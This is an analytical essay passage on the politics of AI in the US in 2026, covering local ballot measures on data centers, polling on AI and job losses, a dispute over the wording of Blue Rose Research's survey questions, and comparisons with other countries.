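In a petition experiment that Battiston and colleagues ran in three countries in late 2024, optimistic and balanced statements about AI made people slightly less willing to sign, which gave politicians reason to doubt that AI would win them votes. But the abstract's conclusion that politicizing AI reduces mobilization is too strong, because the pessimistic statement, the kind an angry candidate would make, had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The drop after the other two statements came mostly from people who had no clear view of AI beforehand. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again around the end of the year, the statements no longer affected their policy views. The experiment shows that one message from an unknown politician does not mobilize people, but it leaves open whether a long campaign would.

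In the midterms of November 3, 2026, US voters decided 41 local measures on data centers. According to Mills, they approved 27 that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement. Reason, writing the day after the election, counted two exceptions. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. These votes were probably held in places where a project had already caused a fight, so the results can't be generalized to the whole country.

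Candidates gained less from the issue. Democrats who took a hard line against data centers ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Democrats did well almost everywhere that day. Reason reports that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who did not, and that operatives in both parties had found the message weak. Reason argues that a Democrat could not stand out by opposing data centers because all candidates had turned against them. Candidates who were already behind may also have been more willing to try a new theme.

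Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that political groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories. One of them, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million in backing from Silicon Valley investors and a co-founder of OpenAI.

The midterms therefore support Battiston and colleagues' point that a party gains little from raising an issue that unites voters. Voters of both parties agreed on data centers, and neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In April, 51 percent of voters in the Fox poll thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. By September, Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). On data centers alone, Democrats had a 21-point advantage among voters in battleground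 races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). A climate campaign group released that poll, so it may overstate the Democrats' advantage.

But agreement did not stop people from acting when the ballot gave them a direct choice. The petitions in the experiment asked for general policies on AI, whereas a local measure decides whether a particular building goes up. Politicians also stopped avoiding the subject. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, and Abbott lost while Shapiro won.

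### Are data centers a stand-in for jobs?

The evidence is mixed on whether voters oppose data centers because AI takes jobs, but electricity seems to matter more to them. If jobs are the reason, the local measures are an early form of blocking policy, and people are less lenient toward machines than they seemed. In a Politico poll from early 2026, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29 percent said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, 24 percent said blackouts and 21 percent said job losses. In the same poll, 37 percent supported a new data center in their area and 28 percent opposed it. Support fell to 23 percent if the center added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50.

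Data centers can also provoke resistance for reasons other than jobs. Amsterdam stopped approving new ones for a year in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, because they took up so much land and power.

Still, work comes up when Americans explain what they dislike. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works." Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years learning a trade and taking on debt, only for AI to close off the career. Mamo thought voters were angry less about any one thing AI had done than about losing control of a fast-changing world. In Pennsylvania, the Democrat Paige Cognetti appealed to an older grievance in an advertisement: "Big companies have come before, taken what they wanted" (quoted in Garekar 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter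 anger in US battleground states*). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a convenient proxy for larger debates about the future and links the anger to inequality and the power of technology billionaires.

A local ban on data centers does almost nothing to protect workers. If the invented town refuses a data center, its accountants and translators can still lose work to software that runs in another state. A ban makes sense for voters worried about their electricity bills, but not for those trying to save jobs, just as tariffs make little sense for a waiter trying to protect his job. Data centers are easier to notice and oppose than AI software or machines installed inside existing workplaces, because they are large buildings with known addresses and owners.

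### Stopping employers or helping workers

Proposals to block AI directly have come from both parties, but most target data centers rather than layoffs. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, called in late 2025 for a national halt to new data centers. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, wanted local governments to be able to refuse them.

Limits on replacing workers are much less developed. Mamo suggested rules on AI-related layoffs but admitted they would be hard to enforce, because it is often unclear whether automation caused a job loss. "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet," Mamo said.

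Toscano and Stone found that 76 percent of voters wanted a weaker measure, a federal law requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, had introduced a similar bill in November 2025. Such a law would not prevent layoffs, but it could change whom people blame, since workers often don't learn that a machine was the reason. It might also encourage some companies to blame AI falsely.

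When Toscano and Stone showed people Senator Hawley's statement that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth," without naming him, 44 percent agreed. The institute had already campaigned against a federal ban on state AI laws. It also ran an experiment in which respondents read about a congressional candidate's position on AI. Trump voters in strongly Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies. But the positions concerned harm to children, state regulation and permits for power plants, so the experiment doesn't show that a promise to protect jobs from AI would win votes.

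The most detailed figures on compensation come from a March 2026 Blue Rose Research survey of 6,594 people. Each question offered a choice between two or three statements.

| Answer | All | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits | 58 | 67 | 50 |
| Give tech companies incentives to innovate, even if that eliminates jobs | 20 | 15 | 24 |
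| Government should make sure there are new, good-paying jobs | 54 | 57 | 51 |
| Government should give people money directly | 17 | 21 | 13 |
| Government should not intervene | 15 | 8 | 22 |
| Pay for it with a tax on companies that profit most from AI | 49 | 47 | 50 |
| Pay for it with a tax on fortunes above $50 million | 27 | 33 | 20 |

*Percentage choosing each answer in the survey by Blue Rose Research, by vote in the 2024 presidential election. The wording is shortened. The rest were not sure.*

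Three times as many people preferred new jobs as preferred direct payments, and the parties differed little. That fits earlier evidence that many people value work for more than the pay. Trump voters were as willing as Harris voters to tax the companies that gain most from AI, at least when the only alternative was a wealth tax.

Partisan differences reappear when people answer in their own words. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) reports what nearly 1,000 voters said people should do to earn a living and feel a sense of purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Democrats mentioned a basic income about seven times as often as Republicans did, while Republicans mentioned skilled trades about twice as often as Democrats did. The most common answer overall was work that needs human contact, such as nursing and teaching. Many of these voters described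 how individuals should adapt, not what the government should do.

### The dispute over Blue Rose's questions

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes innovation, attacked the Blue Rose results in *Polling as Propaganda*. It calls the Blue Rose report a Democratic messaging document because the last slides are about which videos raise support for Democrats. Its main complaint is that the questions force false choices, as the first two rows of the table show. One answer pairs help for workers with lower profits, and the other pairs innovation with lost jobs. A person who wants both innovation and help for workers has no answer to choose, and neither answer mentions cheaper goods or higher productivity.

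This criticism is right, so the 58 to 20 split is close to worthless as a measure of how people would trade growth against protection. Another result in the same survey suggests that the wording or the setting influenced people's answers. Fifty-six percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52 percent were concerned about losing a job for any reason. The second group should include everyone in the first.

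ITIF's charge that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of a "rigged" economy is weaker. The phrases it objects to, about new technology stacking the deck, come from the report's introduction. Blue Rose did offer a loaded answer when it asked whether America is rigged for the elite, but that was in December 2025, in a different survey from the March questions on AI and jobs.

ITIF also objects to a sample advertisement that said AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis. It is far above the 9 percent of workers in Goldman Sachs' forecast. The advertisement then promised a guaranteed job, health care and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires. Blue Rose says that, in tests of over 1,000 videos, populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. If so, naming a culprit and offering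 a remedy may work where the plain statements in the three-country experiment did not, much as rhetoric against the rich raised support for redistribution in Britain. But the videos combined an alarming claim, a villain and a generous promise, so it is unclear which of these changed people's views. People also watched them in a survey, without hearing an opposing reply.

The Annenberg surveys, which were worded much more plainly than Blue Rose's, show the same broad direction of opinion. They found that about two thirds of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including 58 percent of Republicans by the summer. ITIF itself agrees that people's worries are real and that governments do a poor job of helping displaced workers find new jobs.

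Despite the support for action, 63 percent of respondents in the January Fox poll lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI properly. Americans had shown similar doubts about its ability to prevent layoffs caused by technology.

### Foreigners in the AI debate

The United States already limits foreign workers in skilled jobs, although politicians have not usually presented these limits as an answer to AI. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the program that technology workers resented in the survey described earlier. His order cited high unemployment among recent computer science graduates. Programming is also one of the occupations most exposed to AI. If AI is the larger reason companies hire fewer young programmers, the fee is aimed at the wrong cause and could leave most of the problem unsolved. But skilled migrants do compete for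 those jobs, so the order is not entirely wrong about the cause.

Trump has attacked automation when foreigners stood to gain from it. In December 2024, as president-elect, he sided with dockworkers who were resisting machines at American ports, arguing that foreign companies would take the savings home and should hire Americans instead. As president, he has championed American AI. The nationalist voters in Chaudoin and Mangini's model would behave the same way.

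### The same worries elsewhere

Battiston and colleagues found that worries about AI and jobs are much the same in Germany and Italy as in the United States. But the study of 33 national parliaments found few speeches about AI and work and almost no proposals for compensation.

One reason may be that most countries host less of the AI industry. An Italian translator who loses work to American software has no local data center to vote against and no Italian company to tax. Blocking data centers is easier to demand where they are located, so the United States is an unusual case as well as the best-documented one.
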